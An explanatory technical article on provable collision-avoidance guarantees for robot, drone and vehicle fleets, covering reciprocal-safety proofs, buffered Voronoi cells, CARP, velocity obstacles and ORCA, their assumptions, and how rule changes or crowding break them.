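# Safe-separation guarantees for fleets of autonomous vehicles and drones: how they work, what they assume, and what happens when planners change their own rules

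## What does a safe-separation guarantee promise?

A safe-separation guarantee is a theorem that vehicles will never come closer to one another than a set distance if they all obey a stated rule, provided that certain assumptions about the vehicles and their surroundings hold. Researchers have proved such theorems for warehouse robots, drones, cars and aircraft.

The largest fleet of this kind works indoors. Amazon has deployed its one-millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 facilities. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* dates the announcement to 30 June 2025 and notes that many of the mobile units carry shelves inside restricted areas, while a newer model, Proteus, shares its space with people. Each robot is a vehicle with a position (the location of its centre) and a speed. A planner, software on the vehicle or on a central computer, chooses the vehicle's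 next motion or its whole path. The separation distance is the minimum distance the designers allow between the centres of two vehicles. For round robots, it must exceed the sum of their radii so that they don't touch. The rule consists of a constraint that the planner's every choice must satisfy and the constraint's parameters, such as the separation distance or a braking margin. A simple rule would be to enter a floor cell only if no other vehicle occupies or has reserved it.

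Sailors were working out how to avoid collisions long before roboticists were. A ship's officer uses a plotting sheet called a manoeuvring board to draw another ship's motion relative to his own and find which courses and speeds would bring the two together. The British Admiralty had printed instructions for such a device by 1903. Roboticists rediscovered the construction several times, once in 1989 under the sailors' name for it. In 1993 Fiorini and Shiller introduced it as the velocity obstacle, the set of velocities that end in a collision if the other vehicle keeps its present velocity. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha published a reciprocal version in 2008 for cases where the other vehicle is also dodging. A separate line of work, multi-agent path finding, represents the floor as a grid or network and computes collision-free paths for all the vehicles together. Large fleets came later than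 most of this theory. Amazon's began with the purchase of the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026), and a set of AI models called DeepFleet now coordinates its traffic. The drone-delivery company Zipline had completed more than 2.5 million commercial deliveries by July 2026, with every flight fully autonomous (Zipline, 2026).

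### The form of the theorem

Write pᵢ(t) for the position of vehicle i at time t, and d for the separation distance. Most guarantees in the field are variants of one statement:

If the vehicles start at least d apart and assumptions A1 to An hold, then ‖pᵢ(t) − pⱼ(t)‖ ≥ d for any two vehicles i and j at every later time t.

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. In *R3R*, Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) prove a theorem of this form for vehicles that can exchange messages only within a limited range. Their guarantee also keeps every vehicle clear of fixed obstacles. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) replaces d with the sum of the two vehicles' radii. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (2026) states the condition for warehouse vehicles on a grid, where time advances in steps. No two vehicles may occupy the same cell at the same time,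 and no two may swap cells between one step and the next. Without the ban on swapping, two vehicles could drive straight through each other and never share a cell.

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, so a collision shows that at least one assumption was false at the time, not that the theorem is wrong. An assumption can also be false for months without an accident, because vehicles are usually far apart, and a late message or a wrong position estimate then does no harm. An accident-free record is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions hold.

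A measured collision rate is a different kind of claim from a guarantee. Zipline (2026) reports more than 135 million autonomous miles safely flown, which Logistics Update Africa's *Zipline's 13X growth fuels US expansion, new hires* describes as miles without a safety incident. If that is accurate, zero incidents in 135 million miles are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about one per 45 million miles. That bound applies only if future miles resemble past ones, and Zipline's plans make this doubtful. Zipline and Uber aim for one million deliveries a day, and at that pace the network would match its total commercial deliveries up to July 2026 in about two and a half days. With ten times as many aircraft in the same airspace, there are roughly a hundred times as many pairs that could meet.

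A controller with a perfect safety record in small fleets can still fail in larger ones. Vielmetti and colleagues compared their method, R3R, with a simulated conventional predictive controller, which treats separation as a hard constraint but relaxes it, at a heavy penalty, when it finds no solution. With a communication radius of 10 units, the conventional controller had a safety rate of 100% at every fleet size they tried from 4 to 14 vehicles, but only 75% with 16. The theorem for R3R holds for any number of vehicles, because its proof takes an arbitrary pair and shows that the two cannot collide. It still depends on assumptions that a simulation can satisfy by construction but a real fleet cannot.

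### Safety and liveness

In this literature, safety means only that no two vehicles ever come too close. Liveness is the separate property that every vehicle eventually reaches its goal, and a theorem can guarantee safety without guaranteeing liveness.

*Reciprocal Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance with Asymmetric State Uncertainty* (Shah, Angeris and Schwager, 2021) describes the extreme case, which it calls the trivial method. Every vehicle assumes that the others might be anywhere, finds no safe position to move to, and stays where it is. If the vehicles start apart, they stay apart, so the fleet satisfies the theorem even though no vehicle goes anywhere. An earlier version, *Fast Reciprocal Collision Avoidance Under Measurement Uncertainty* (2019), includes the same case and notes that a method's usefulness depends heavily on how well it chooses motions, whereas its freedom from collisions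 does not.

A fleet that starts out moving can still get stuck. In a deadlock, vehicles wait for one another forever; in a livelock, they keep adjusting their motion but make no progress. *OpenRing* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a deadlock forms on a warehouse floor with one-way aisles. A ring closes when every aisle segment around a block is full and the vehicle at the head of each segment is waiting for a space that only the vehicles ahead, which are also waiting, can free. If each segment has room for two vehicles, eight in the wrong places are enough to close the ring, even in a building with few vehicles. Ordinary congestion clears when demand falls, but a closed ring lasts as long as the routes stay fixed. In the paper's experiments, three standard planners deadlocked in 80 of 126 runs over eight floor layouts when vehicles had to strictly follow the planned order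 of passage at crossings. None of the 126 runs deadlocked once Lin and colleagues added a guard that blocks any move that would close a ring and let the planned order lapse after a bounded time.

The problem R3R addresses includes both keeping vehicles apart and getting them to their goals, but Vielmetti and colleagues prove only that the vehicles keep apart and avoid obstacles. In their densest simulation, with 128 vehicles in a city-like map, no pair came within the separation distance, and 97% of the vehicles reached their goals. The rest deadlocked in a crowded area until the time limit ran out.

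The two properties also conflict. In *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026) point out that a vehicle which plans for the worst admissible behaviour of every neighbour may find no safe way forward and freeze. This caution means fewer deliveries, so an operator who wants a faster fleet always has a reason to loosen the rule that the safety theorem depends on.

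### How long the guarantee lasts

The strongest guarantee promises separation at every later time, but many methods guarantee less. The weakest useful guarantee covers one time step. Shah and colleagues derive such a guarantee for drones, which cannot stop instantly. They give each vehicle a stopping set, the positions it might reach while braking, and require these sets to stay clear of one another. This proves separation only from one step to the next. To extend the proof to all times, they need a further condition, that a vehicle that finds no safe move at two successive steps has come to rest by the second.

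Other methods check a plan over a finite horizon, such as the next few seconds. Vielmetti and colleagues place most recent planning-based methods in this class. A plan can pass this check and still lead to a state with no safe continuation. Suppose two vehicles that must stay at least 2 metres apart are driving towards each other in a narrow aisle. They are 60 metres apart, each is moving at 10 metres per second, and each can brake at 5 metres per second squared. A plan to carry on for two seconds passes the check, because the vehicles are still 20 metres apart when it ends. But each then needs 10 metres to stop, so together they use up the whole gap.

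A guarantee for all time has to exclude such dead ends. This requires recursive feasibility, which means that if an acceptable plan exists now, one will also exist the next time the vehicle plans. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) notes that some methods that replan over a moving horizon don't guarantee this. R3R does so by requiring every path a vehicle commits to to end in a motion it can keep up indefinitely, such as flying in a circle. A vehicle that finds no valid new path continues on the old one.

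### One planner or many

A central planner computes the motions of the whole fleet. It can detect every conflict in advance and offer strong guarantees, but the computation grows with the fleet and a single failure can affect every vehicle. In a decentralised scheme, each vehicle has its own planner, which uses what that vehicle senses or receives in messages. The computation for each plan then depends mainly on the number of nearby vehicles. In the 32-vehicle simulations of R3R, a vehicle had 4.7 neighbours on average when it replanned, and the step took 1.4 milliseconds.

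The distinction between centralized and decentralized methods is not always clear. Vielmetti and colleagues observe that several methods spread the computation over the vehicles but still centralize the information, because each vehicle must receive the full planned path of every other. At the decentralized extreme, Sinhmar and colleagues use no messages. Each vehicle keeps to its path and changes only its speed, in response to the relative positions and velocities it senses. Their proof needs explicit conditions on sensing range and on how quickly the vehicles respond, whereas a proof for a centralized method would need conditions on the link between the computer and the fleet.

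### What the proofs assume

Eight assumptions recur, though few theorems need all of them.

- A1, safe start: at the first moment every pair of vehicles is at least the separation distance apart, with room to brake where the vehicles need it.
- A2, known dynamics: each vehicle moves as the model in the proof predicts, within stated limits on speed, acceleration and turning.
- A3, correct sensing: the true position of every other vehicle lies within the range that the estimates allow.
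- A4, timely messages: whatever the vehicles must tell one another arrives before anyone acts on older information.
- A5, feasibility: at least one available motion satisfies all the constraints, or a safe fallback exists.
- A6, reciprocity: the other vehicles obey the same or a matching rule and do their share of the avoiding.
- A7, correct software: the code on the vehicles computes what the proof describes, and does so in time.
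- A8, fixed rule: the rule and its parameters stay as they were when someone proved the theorem.

Authors usually state the first six where they apply, leave the seventh to whoever builds the system, and mostly leave the eighth unstated. R3R is typical. In it, Vielmetti and colleagues number three assumptions: all vehicles share the same separation distance and communication radius, messages within that radius arrive instantly, and no two neighbours replan at the same moment. They only imply that the shared distance stays constant, by writing its symbol without a time index. If one vehicle halved its own value mid-flight, the theorem would no longer apply to it or to its neighbours.

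In OpenRing, Lin and colleagues set out to assume nothing about the planner. Its proposals may be wrong, late, inconsistent with each other or missing, and it may change routes while the vehicles are driving. The guarantee still holds because a separate guard checks each proposal and the vehicles meet a short list of conditions on spacing and on how they pass through crossings. The guard applies the same test throughout, and the planner cannot change it. The guarantee still depends on A8, here as an assumption about the guard.

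## Why can vehicles that follow one common rule not collide?

If every vehicle moves only to places where no other vehicle can be at that moment, no two can be in the same place at once. Shah and colleagues turned this observation into a general proof for a class of methods they call reciprocally safe. The proof is short enough that a reader can trace each assumption to the line that depends on it.

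### Two sets and a rule

Time advances in steps. At step t, vehicle i is at position pᵢ(t), and its planner holds, for every other vehicle j, a set of places where j might be one step later. Call this set Eᵢⱼ(t). It can have any shape and size, from a small ellipse around a vehicle that i tracks well to half the floor. The proof requires only that the set be correct, a condition called consistency:

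pⱼ(t+1) ∈ Eᵢⱼ(t)

In words, j's true position at the next step lies somewhere in the set. The planner also holds a set Pᵢ(t) of positions that i may move to. This set may not share a single point with any of the sets E:

Pᵢ(t) ∩ Eᵢⱼ(t) = ∅ for every other vehicle j

Under the rule, vehicle i moves to a point in Pᵢ(t), or stays where it is if Pᵢ(t) is empty. The proof works for any choice of point in the set, so a planner can choose the one nearest its goal or the one that uses the least battery. The vehicles do not need to exchange messages, and two of them may have quite different estimates of where a third will be.

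### The three cases

Suppose two vehicles, i and j, are some distance apart at step t. The proof shows that they are still apart at step t+1 by considering each combination of empty and non-empty sets separately.

Suppose Pᵢ(t) and Eᵢⱼ(t) each contain at least one point. Vehicle i moves to a point of Pᵢ(t), which lies outside Eᵢⱼ(t) because the two sets share no points. By consistency, vehicle j's new position lies inside Eᵢⱼ(t), so the two vehicles cannot be in the same place. The argument does not use Pⱼ(t), and what j does matters only because i's estimate of j has to be right.

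Now suppose Pᵢ(t) contains points but Pⱼ(t) is empty. Vehicle j stays put while i moves, and the same argument applies, provided that Eᵢⱼ(t) includes j's current position. If Pᵢ(t) is the empty set instead, the roles are exchanged, so i stays put and j must move clear of i, using its own estimate of i. The proof relies directly on reciprocity here, because a vehicle with an empty set can only stand still and depend on the other vehicle to obey the rule.

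If both sets are empty, neither vehicle moves, so the two stay apart. This case relies on the vehicles being apart at the start, and therefore after each later step by the same reasoning, and on their ability to stop within a single step. Because i and j could be any two vehicles and t any step, the fleet stays free of collisions as long as the assumptions hold.

The proof compares positions only at the steps, so it doesn't rule out two vehicles swapping places between steps if each correctly expects the other to leave. On a warehouse grid, a separate ban on swapping prevents this. In open space, the designer has to choose the sets so that the paths between steps are also clear.

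So far, the proof also shows only that the two centres never coincide, so they could still come arbitrarily close. To guarantee the separation distance d, Shah and colleagues surround every permitted position with a ball of radius d and require the whole ball to lie outside the sets E. By the same argument, the centres then stay at least d apart if they start at least d apart.

### Where a correct estimate comes from

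Consistency is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because i must know something about where j will be next without being told. One way is to use j's physical limits. If j can move at most 3 metres per step, i can include every point within 3 metres of j in Eᵢⱼ, and the estimate will be correct whatever j's planner decides. This takes a lot of room. Two vehicles 2 metres apart would be within each other's reach, so each would have to back away by more than a metre, and a crowded floor may not have the space.

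The other way is to rely on the rule. If the rule requires j's planner to keep j within a known region, i can use that region as Eᵢⱼ. This region is smaller than the full region j could physically reach, so i has more room to move, but the estimate is correct only as long as j follows the rule.

*Fast Reciprocal Collision Avoidance Under Measurement Uncertainty* gives the earlier version of the proof, which counts a point as reachable only if it is both within the vehicle's speed limit and in the vehicle's own region of space. The proof relies on three facts: each vehicle picks a point that it can reach and no other vehicle can, the reachable sets are closed and bounded, and every vehicle can always stay where it is. The 2021 version builds the first fact into the definitions of E and P and keeps the third as the second branch of the rule.

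### The buffered Voronoi cell

The best-known method of this class divides the floor among the vehicles. A vehicle's Voronoi cell is the set of points nearer to it than to any other vehicle. The boundary between two neighbouring cells lies on the midline, the perpendicular bisector of the segment between the two vehicles. In *Fast, On-line Collision Avoidance for Dynamic Vehicles Using Buffered Voronoi Cells*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2017) pulled each boundary back by a buffer to make room for the vehicle's body. They proved that vehicles that stay in their buffered cells do not collide, provided a planner can set each vehicle's velocity instantly. Each vehicle needs only the relative positions of its neighbours, which it can sense for itself.

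Two round vehicles of radius 1 metre have their centres at 0 and 10 metres along a line, so the midline is at 5 metres. Each vehicle must keep its centre on its own side of the midline and at least its own radius away from it, so the first may go up to 4 metres and the second down to 6. Wherever they move within these limits, their centres stay at least 2 metres apart and their bodies do not overlap. In the notation of the general proof, P for the first vehicle is everything up to 4 metres, and its E for the second is everything from 6 metres on.

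Suppose both vehicles drive as far as the rule allows, to 4 and 6 metres. The new midline is again at 5 metres and the limits have not moved, so each vehicle can stay or retreat but not advance. The current position of a vehicle that obeys the rule is therefore always inside its next cell. This agrees with Zhu, Brito and Alonso-Mora (2022), who state in *Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells* that no cell is empty while the vehicles are free of collisions. The cells are also convex, so a straight line between two points in a cell stays inside it. If both vehicles drive straight to their next positions, neither leaves its own cell on the way, and they cannot swap places.

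The same example ends in a deadlock if each vehicle's goal lies beyond the other vehicle. Even on an open floor, where they could drive round each other, each vehicle's current position may be the permitted point nearest to its goal. A planner that always picks the nearest permitted point will then keep the vehicle there forever.

Shah and colleagues use a slightly different margin, which they chose to simplify the presentation. In their version a point y belongs to vehicle i's cell if

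‖y − pᵢ‖² + ε ≤ ‖y − pⱼ‖² for every other vehicle j,

where ε is a positive constant. The proof that the cells are disjoint takes one line. A point in both cells would have to be closer to i than to j and also closer to j than to i, each time by at least ε in squared distance. But a constant margin on squared distances doesn't give a constant gap. For two vehicles a distance D apart, the gap between the cells works out at ε/D. An ε of 20 square metres reproduces the 2-metre gap at 10 metres, but leaves only 1 metre when the vehicles start the step 20 metres apart. A designer who needs a fixed separation distance should use the fixed buffer.

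In either version, the second vehicle stays beyond 6 metres only because its planner obeys the rule. If it drives to 5 metres while the first is at 4, they collide even though the first vehicle has followed the rule. Zhu and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on the other robots following the same rule. The two vehicles must also agree on where the midline is, and they may not if their position estimates are noisy.

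Software can also fail to find a permitted point. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) simulates drones that use buffered cells, with the buffer enlarged to allow for noise. Each drone searches for a point in its cell by correcting its desired position against one boundary after another, for at most 200 rounds. In dense jams the search sometimes failed to find one. The drone then stays where it is, moves to the last point the search reached, or takes a short step away from its neighbours, whichever has the largest worst-case margin, and the simulation records a "compromise event". The general proof allows only staying. A drone that moves may leave the region where its neighbours' planners place it, which makes their estimates wrong even though every drone followed its program.

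### CARP

Shah and colleagues' method, Collision Avoidance by Reciprocal Projections (CARP), uses the whole set E for each neighbour instead of the exact position that the buffered Voronoi cell requires. A vehicle's cell consists of the points at least as close to the vehicle as to any point in any neighbour's E. At each step, the vehicle heads for the point in its cell nearest to its goal, called the projection of the goal onto the cell.

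The difficulty is computational. Write x for the vehicle's position. A candidate point y is at least as close to x as to another point z when ‖y − x‖² ≤ ‖y − z‖². The term ‖y‖² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves an inequality that is linear in y:

‖x‖² − 2y·x ≤ ‖z‖² − 2y·z

This has to hold for every point z in the ellipse E, so there are infinitely many inequalities to check. Checking the z that makes the right-hand side smallest is enough, but finding it is itself an optimisation problem, and the answer changes with y. CARP replaces that minimum with an explicit formula containing one extra non-negative number, λ, for each ellipse. For every λ the formula gives a value no greater than the true minimum, and for the best λ the two are equal. A point that passes the test for even one λ is therefore in the cell. If the solver chooses a poor λ, the vehicle has less room to move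 but is still safe.

Setting up and solving the problem with 100 neighbours in three dimensions took a median of 17.12 milliseconds on a 2015 laptop, and at most 36.77 milliseconds, over 285 random instances. In a simulation with noisy position estimates, vehicles using reciprocal velocity obstacles came closer than the collision threshold of 0.4 metres, while those using CARP avoided this by taking longer paths. In another simulation, ten drones crossed a cube 10 metres wide at up to 6 metres per second, with measurement errors of up to 1 metre, and their centres stayed at least 1.6 metres apart.

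Shah and colleagues also flew two real quadrotors, which stayed at least 1.78 metres apart with the basic method and 2.29 metres apart with a version that plans smooth curves. The flights are good evidence that the computation runs fast enough on board, at 80 plans per second, but weak evidence about consistency in a working fleet, because a motion-capture system gave each drone its position and each had only one other drone to avoid.

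### Vehicles that need room to stop

A flying drone cannot stay put when it has no permitted position, so for drones Shah and colleagues change the second branch of the rule to require that the vehicle end the step somewhere in its stopping set.

A small example shows why that gives separation for only one step. Two drones face each other at 0 and 10 metres, and each may slide up to 2 metres towards the other in a step while it brakes. Their stopping sets run from 0 to 2 metres and from 8 to 10, so they do not touch. If neither drone finds a permitted position for several steps in a row, they may be at 2 and 8 metres after one step, at 4 and 6 after two, and both at 5 after three, where they collide. Each slide stays within the drone's stopping set for that step, but the proof allows for only one slide. If a braking vehicle must also come to rest after one step, the drones stop at 2 and 8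 metres.

The extension as first stated has a further gap. It requires i's stopping set, measured from any permitted position, to stay clear of the places where j might be next, but not of the places j might slide into afterwards. Suppose the two drones have just moved to 4 and 6.5 metres. The first can slide forward to 6 metres and the second back to 4.5, so neither can reach the other's current position. They stay apart if only one has to brake, but if both brake at once they can collide, because their stopping sets overlap between 4.5 and 6 metres. In the quadrotor version of CARP, Shah and colleagues remove this overlap by enlarging each set E by the other vehicle's stopping distance. In that version, a quadrotor that finds no new path falls back on its previous one.

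*Distributed Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems under Topological Constraints* (2026) applies buffered Voronoi constraints to every step of a planned path. It ensures recursive feasibility by requiring the path to end in a state that the vehicle can hold indefinitely, such as a stop.

*Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) gives each vehicle a region that it can remain in. Keeping the old region replaces standing still in the simpler proof, and the proof again considers each pair of vehicles. If both keep their old regions, the regions remain disjoint. A vehicle may adopt a new region only if it overlaps neither the other vehicle's old region nor its proposed new one, so the regions also remain disjoint when one or both vehicles switch. Vehicles must be aware of each other to make this comparison. *Provably Safe Decentralized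 Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026) explicitly assumes that any two vehicles whose newly generated regions overlap detect each other.

### Changes that keep the proof intact

Designers rarely use a method exactly as published, so they need to know which changes leave its proof valid. Shah and colleagues identify one kind, which they call a refinement. It replaces each permitted set P in a reciprocally safe method with a smaller set inside P, or each estimate E with a smaller set inside E, or both. The original P and E had no point in common, so the smaller sets have none either. The new method is therefore also free of collisions and requires no new proof.

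The result applies to any rule that only removes positions from P, which can include a speed cap, a no-go area or a preference for passing on the right. *V-RVO* (Arul and Manocha, 2021) combines buffered Voronoi cells with the cones that velocity-based methods use to exclude directions of travel, and Shah and colleagues cite it as a refinement of the plain cells. Shah and colleagues' own smooth curves for quadrotors are another refinement, because every curve ends at a point that the basic method would also have permitted.

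The estimates must also remain consistent. A smaller E helps only if it still contains the other vehicle's next position, so a planner that shrinks E without ensuring this has not refined its estimate.

The same condition limits how P may shrink. Suppose two carts, treated as points, travel in a convoy, with the follower at 0 metres and the leader at 3. The leader has always advanced by at least 1 metre per step, so the follower estimates that the leader will next be between 4 and 6 metres, and the follower may move to 3. Someone then tightens the leader's rule until its permitted set is empty. The leader stays at 3 metres, and the follower drives into it. The follower's estimate became false even though the leader's set only shrank. This cannot happen with fixed-buffer Voronoi cells, because each vehicle's current position is always in its own cell and its neighbours already allow for it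 to stay there.

The refinement result does not extend to larger permitted sets. Subsets of two disjoint sets are also disjoint, but enlarging one of the two sets may make it overlap the other. Shah and colleagues point out that CARP's cells are overly cautious and that many larger sets also stay clear of every E. But each enlargement needs two new checks. Vehicle i can make the first on its own, by comparing its larger set with its estimates of the others. The second check is that the others' estimates of i still contain every position i may now move to, and those estimates are on board the other vehicles. A vehicle that trims its own buffer can therefore pass the first check and fail the second.

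## How do velocity rules divide the work of avoiding a collision?

With buffered Voronoi cells, which limit where a vehicle may be, a vehicle leaves its course only when another is already close. A velocity rule limits how a vehicle may move, so two vehicles can make a small correction while they are still far apart. Each planner then has to decide how much of the correction to leave to the other.

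### The cone of colliding velocities

Suppose two disc-shaped vehicles, A and B, each have a radius of 0.5 metres. Their centres are 10 metres apart, and they are driving straight at each other, each at 1 metre per second. Only their relative motion matters for a collision, so A's planner can treat B as standing still and A as approaching it at 2 metres per second. It can also shrink A to a point and enlarge B to a disc with a radius of 1 metre, the sum of the two radii. The vehicles touch exactly when the point reaches the edge of the enlarged disc.

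The relative velocities that take the point into the disc form a cone with its tip at zero. Write p for the vector from A to B and r for the sum of the radii. A relative velocity v lies in the cone if

‖tv − p‖ < r for some time t > 0,

and the angle θ between the cone's centre line and either side satisfies sin θ = r/‖p‖. Here sin θ is 0.1, so each side is just under 6 degrees from the line to B. Adding B's velocity to every relative velocity in the cone gives the velocity obstacle, the set of A's own velocities that end in a collision if B holds its course. Under Fiorini and Shiller's method in *Motion planning in dynamic environments using velocity obstacles* (1998), a robot chooses only velocities outside it.

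Many later versions count only collisions within a time horizon τ, so that t must lie between 0 and τ. This cuts off the tip of the cone, because discs with a low relative velocity do not touch in time. The two discs in the example would touch after 4.5 seconds, so their present velocities are acceptable under a horizon of 4 seconds but not under one of 10.

A short horizon restricts the vehicles less, but they act later and then need a larger correction. At 10 metres, the smallest change that takes the relative velocity out of the full cone is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres per second, almost at right angles to the direction of travel. At 5 metres, it is 0.4 metres per second.

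### Oscillation and the reciprocal velocity obstacle

Suppose each planner assumes the other vehicle will hold its course. Each vehicle then makes the full change of 0.2 metres per second by swerving to its right, so the relative velocity changes by 0.4, twice what was needed. At the next step, each planner calculates that the other vehicle's swerve has made it safe to go straight again. Both vehicles do so, which puts them back on a collision course, and the cycle repeats.

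Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha (2008), in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, solved this by having each vehicle change its velocity only halfway toward one outside the other's velocity obstacle. In symbols, A may choose v if 2v − v_A lies outside the velocity obstacle, where v_A is A's current velocity. The excluded velocities form the same cone as before, but with its tip at the average of the two vehicles' current velocities. If A adds some change to its velocity and B subtracts the same change from its own, that average stays the same. The cone therefore does not move, and the old velocities remain inside it, so neither planner can return to them.

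The two vehicles' half-adjustments together avoid a collision because the velocities on one side of the cone fill a half-plane, and the average of two points in a half-plane is also in it. If both vehicles pass on the right, A's new velocity v_A′ puts 2v_A′ − v_A − v_B in the half-plane to the right of the cone, and B's new velocity v_B′ puts v_A + v_B − 2v_B′ there too. The average of these two expressions is the new relative velocity, v_A′ − v_B′, which is therefore outside the cone.

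The vehicles must choose the same side, each swerving to its own right or each to its own left. If A swerves to its right and B to its left, both move sideways in the same direction, their relative velocity does not change, and they still collide head-on. Van den Berg and colleagues prove that both vehicles choose the same side when each picks the permitted velocity nearest its current one. In an exactly head-on approach, both sides of the cone are equally near, so the vehicles need a shared convention, such as always swerving right.

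Planners usually pick the permitted velocity nearest the preferred one, which points towards the goal, and then the proof no longer guarantees that two vehicles will choose compatible sides for passing. A third vehicle can also block the choice that two others would have agreed on. *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle* (Snape, van den Berg and colleagues, 2011) describes the resulting "reciprocal dances", in which two robots keep shifting to the same side, in extreme cases forever. The paper's hybrid rule widens the cone on the wrong side to the edge of the full velocity obstacle. A robot that passes on the wrong side must then do all the avoiding itself, whereas on the correct side it can still assume the other will do half. This makes dances much less likely but does not rule them out.

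The shares need not be equal. Van den Berg and colleagues let A take any fraction α of the change as long as B takes 1 − α, and the same proof applies. A loaded cart could take 30% and an empty one 70%. But if both planners are set to 30%, the discs in the example together change velocity by only 0.12 metres per second instead of the required 0.2. If neither replanned, their centres would pass about 0.6 metres apart and the discs would collide. The proof assumes that the fractions add up to one, which neither planner can check from its own setting alone.

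### ORCA and the half-share

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a later rule by van den Berg, Guy, Lin and Manocha, builds the choice of side into the constraint. Each planner finds the smallest change u that takes the relative velocity to the boundary of the cone, cut off at the horizon. It also finds n, the direction that points straight out of the cone at that boundary point. The new velocities must then satisfy

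(v_A′ − v_A − u/2) · n ≥ 0 for A, and (v_B′ − v_B + u/2) · n ≤ 0 for B.

Each condition is linear and confines the vehicle's velocity to a half-plane. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(v_A′ − v_B′) · n ≥ (v_A − v_B + u) · n,

which puts the new relative velocity on the outer side of a line that touches the cone. The cut-off cone is convex, so all of it lies on the inner side of that line. Any pair of velocities that meets the two conditions is therefore free of collisions up to the horizon. Unlike the proof for reciprocal velocity obstacles, this one does not require each vehicle to pick the velocity nearest its current one. With several neighbours, a vehicle has one half-plane for each and picks the velocity nearest its preferred one that lies in all of them. A standard linear program finds it in a fraction of a millisecond, according to Cap, Gregoire and Frazzoli (2016), in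 *Provably Safe and Deadlock-Free Execution of Multi-Robot Plans under Delaying Disturbances*.

In the example, with a horizon of 10 seconds, u is 0.2 metres per second. Each vehicle changes its velocity by 0.1 metres per second, and the centres pass 1 metre apart, so the discs touch without overlapping. A designer who wants clearance enlarges the radii in the calculation.

Suppose A makes its change and B does not. The relative velocity changes by only 0.1 metres per second, half of what is needed to avoid a collision. If both then hold course, the centres pass about 0.5 metres apart and the discs collide, even though A has obeyed the rule exactly.

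That result assumes a single decision held until the vehicles meet. Most planners recompute several times a second, and each time A's planner detects that the pair are still on a collision course, it makes half of the remaining correction. The predicted passing distance rises from 0.5 metres to about 0.75, then 0.88, then 0.94. If A replans often while B is still far away, it makes up most of the missing distance. It never reaches the full metre because it always leaves half of the remaining correction to B, so its safety depends on the extra clearance included in the radii.

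### What the guarantee covers

ORCA guarantees that two vehicles will not collide for τ seconds, the chosen horizon, if both hold their new velocities. Each replanning step renews the guarantee for another τ seconds, provided the new constraints have a solution. *Safe Distributed Motion Coordination for Second-Order Systems with Different Planning Cycles* (Bekris, Grady and colleagues, 2012) lists three criteria for safe motion from earlier work: a robot must account for its own dynamics, reason about how its surroundings will change, and do so over an infinite horizon. The paper classes ORCA as a reactive method and notes that many popular methods of this kind do not meet all three criteria.

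Within the horizon, the proof needs four further assumptions.

Each planner must have the exact positions, velocities and sizes of its neighbours, because A and B calculate u separately and their halves add up to the full change only if they get the same answer. Both vehicles must also be able to change velocity instantly. A small robot can almost do this for the 0.1 metres per second in the example, but a fast or heavy vehicle that has to brake hard cannot. Both must follow the same rule with the same parameters. If A uses a horizon of 10 seconds and B one of 4, A swerves at 10 metres while B's rule does not yet require it to, which at first gives the half-metre pass just described. Each vehicle must also have at least one velocity within its speed limit that satisfies all its constraints at once.

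Even a vehicle that runs the right software can break the third assumption if something stops it from carrying out a command. Cap and colleagues simulated 10 to 50 robots in a hall, an office corridor and a warehouse. Every second, each robot had a set chance, from 0 to 50%, of being unable to move, as if a person had stepped in front of it. ORCA's success rate fell as these interruptions became more frequent. They suggest that this is partly because a halted robot does not make its share of the change, which its neighbours are counting on. The experiment measured whether robots arrived, so it shows the loss of liveness but not how many collisions would occur when one robot fails to do its half.

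### When no velocity meets every constraint

The last of the four assumptions fails in crowds. Three disc-shaped vehicles of radius 0.5 metres stand in a row with their centres 2 metres apart. The middle one is at rest, the outer two approach it at 1 metre per second, and the horizon is 1.5 seconds. Each gap is 1 metre wide, so each outer vehicle may approach the middle one at no more than 0.67 metres per second. Each pair must therefore change its relative velocity by at least a third of a metre per second, and each vehicle in the pair takes half of that, a sixth. The middle vehicle would have to move away from both neighbours at a sixth of a metre per second, which is impossible because they are on opposite sides of it.

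ORCA then picks the velocity that comes closest to meeting the constraints, which here keeps the middle vehicle still. The outer vehicles each slow to 0.83 metres per second. If all three held these velocities, the outer vehicles would hit the middle one after 1.2 seconds, which is within the horizon. The guarantee no longer holds, even though all three vehicles obeyed the rule and could have stopped. They may still avoid a collision, because in this case the outer vehicles slow further each time they replan, but the proof does not ensure that they will slow down enough.

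Other velocity rules penalise velocities that lead to a collision instead of forbidding them. Van den Berg and colleagues score each available velocity by its distance from the preferred one plus a penalty w/t, where t is the time until the collision and w is a weight, and the vehicle takes the velocity with the lowest score. They introduced the score for crowded conditions, but it applies at every step. Suppose w is 1 metre and the preferred velocity leads to a collision in 4 seconds. That velocity scores 0.25, while a safe velocity that differs from it by 0.3 metres per second scores 0.3. The vehicle therefore takes the colliding velocity although a safe one exists, and relies on later steps to correct it. They allow w to differ between vehicles to represent aggressiveness, and a lower w makes a vehicle more likely to choose a velocity that leads to a collision.

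Snape and colleagues instead drop constraints one at a time, starting with the farthest vehicle or obstacle, until some velocity becomes available. Distance is only a rough guide to urgency, since a fast vehicle 10 metres away may arrive before a slow one at 3 metres. They acknowledge that collisions or deadlocks are possible and report seeing the problem only occasionally, in simulations with several hundred vehicles.

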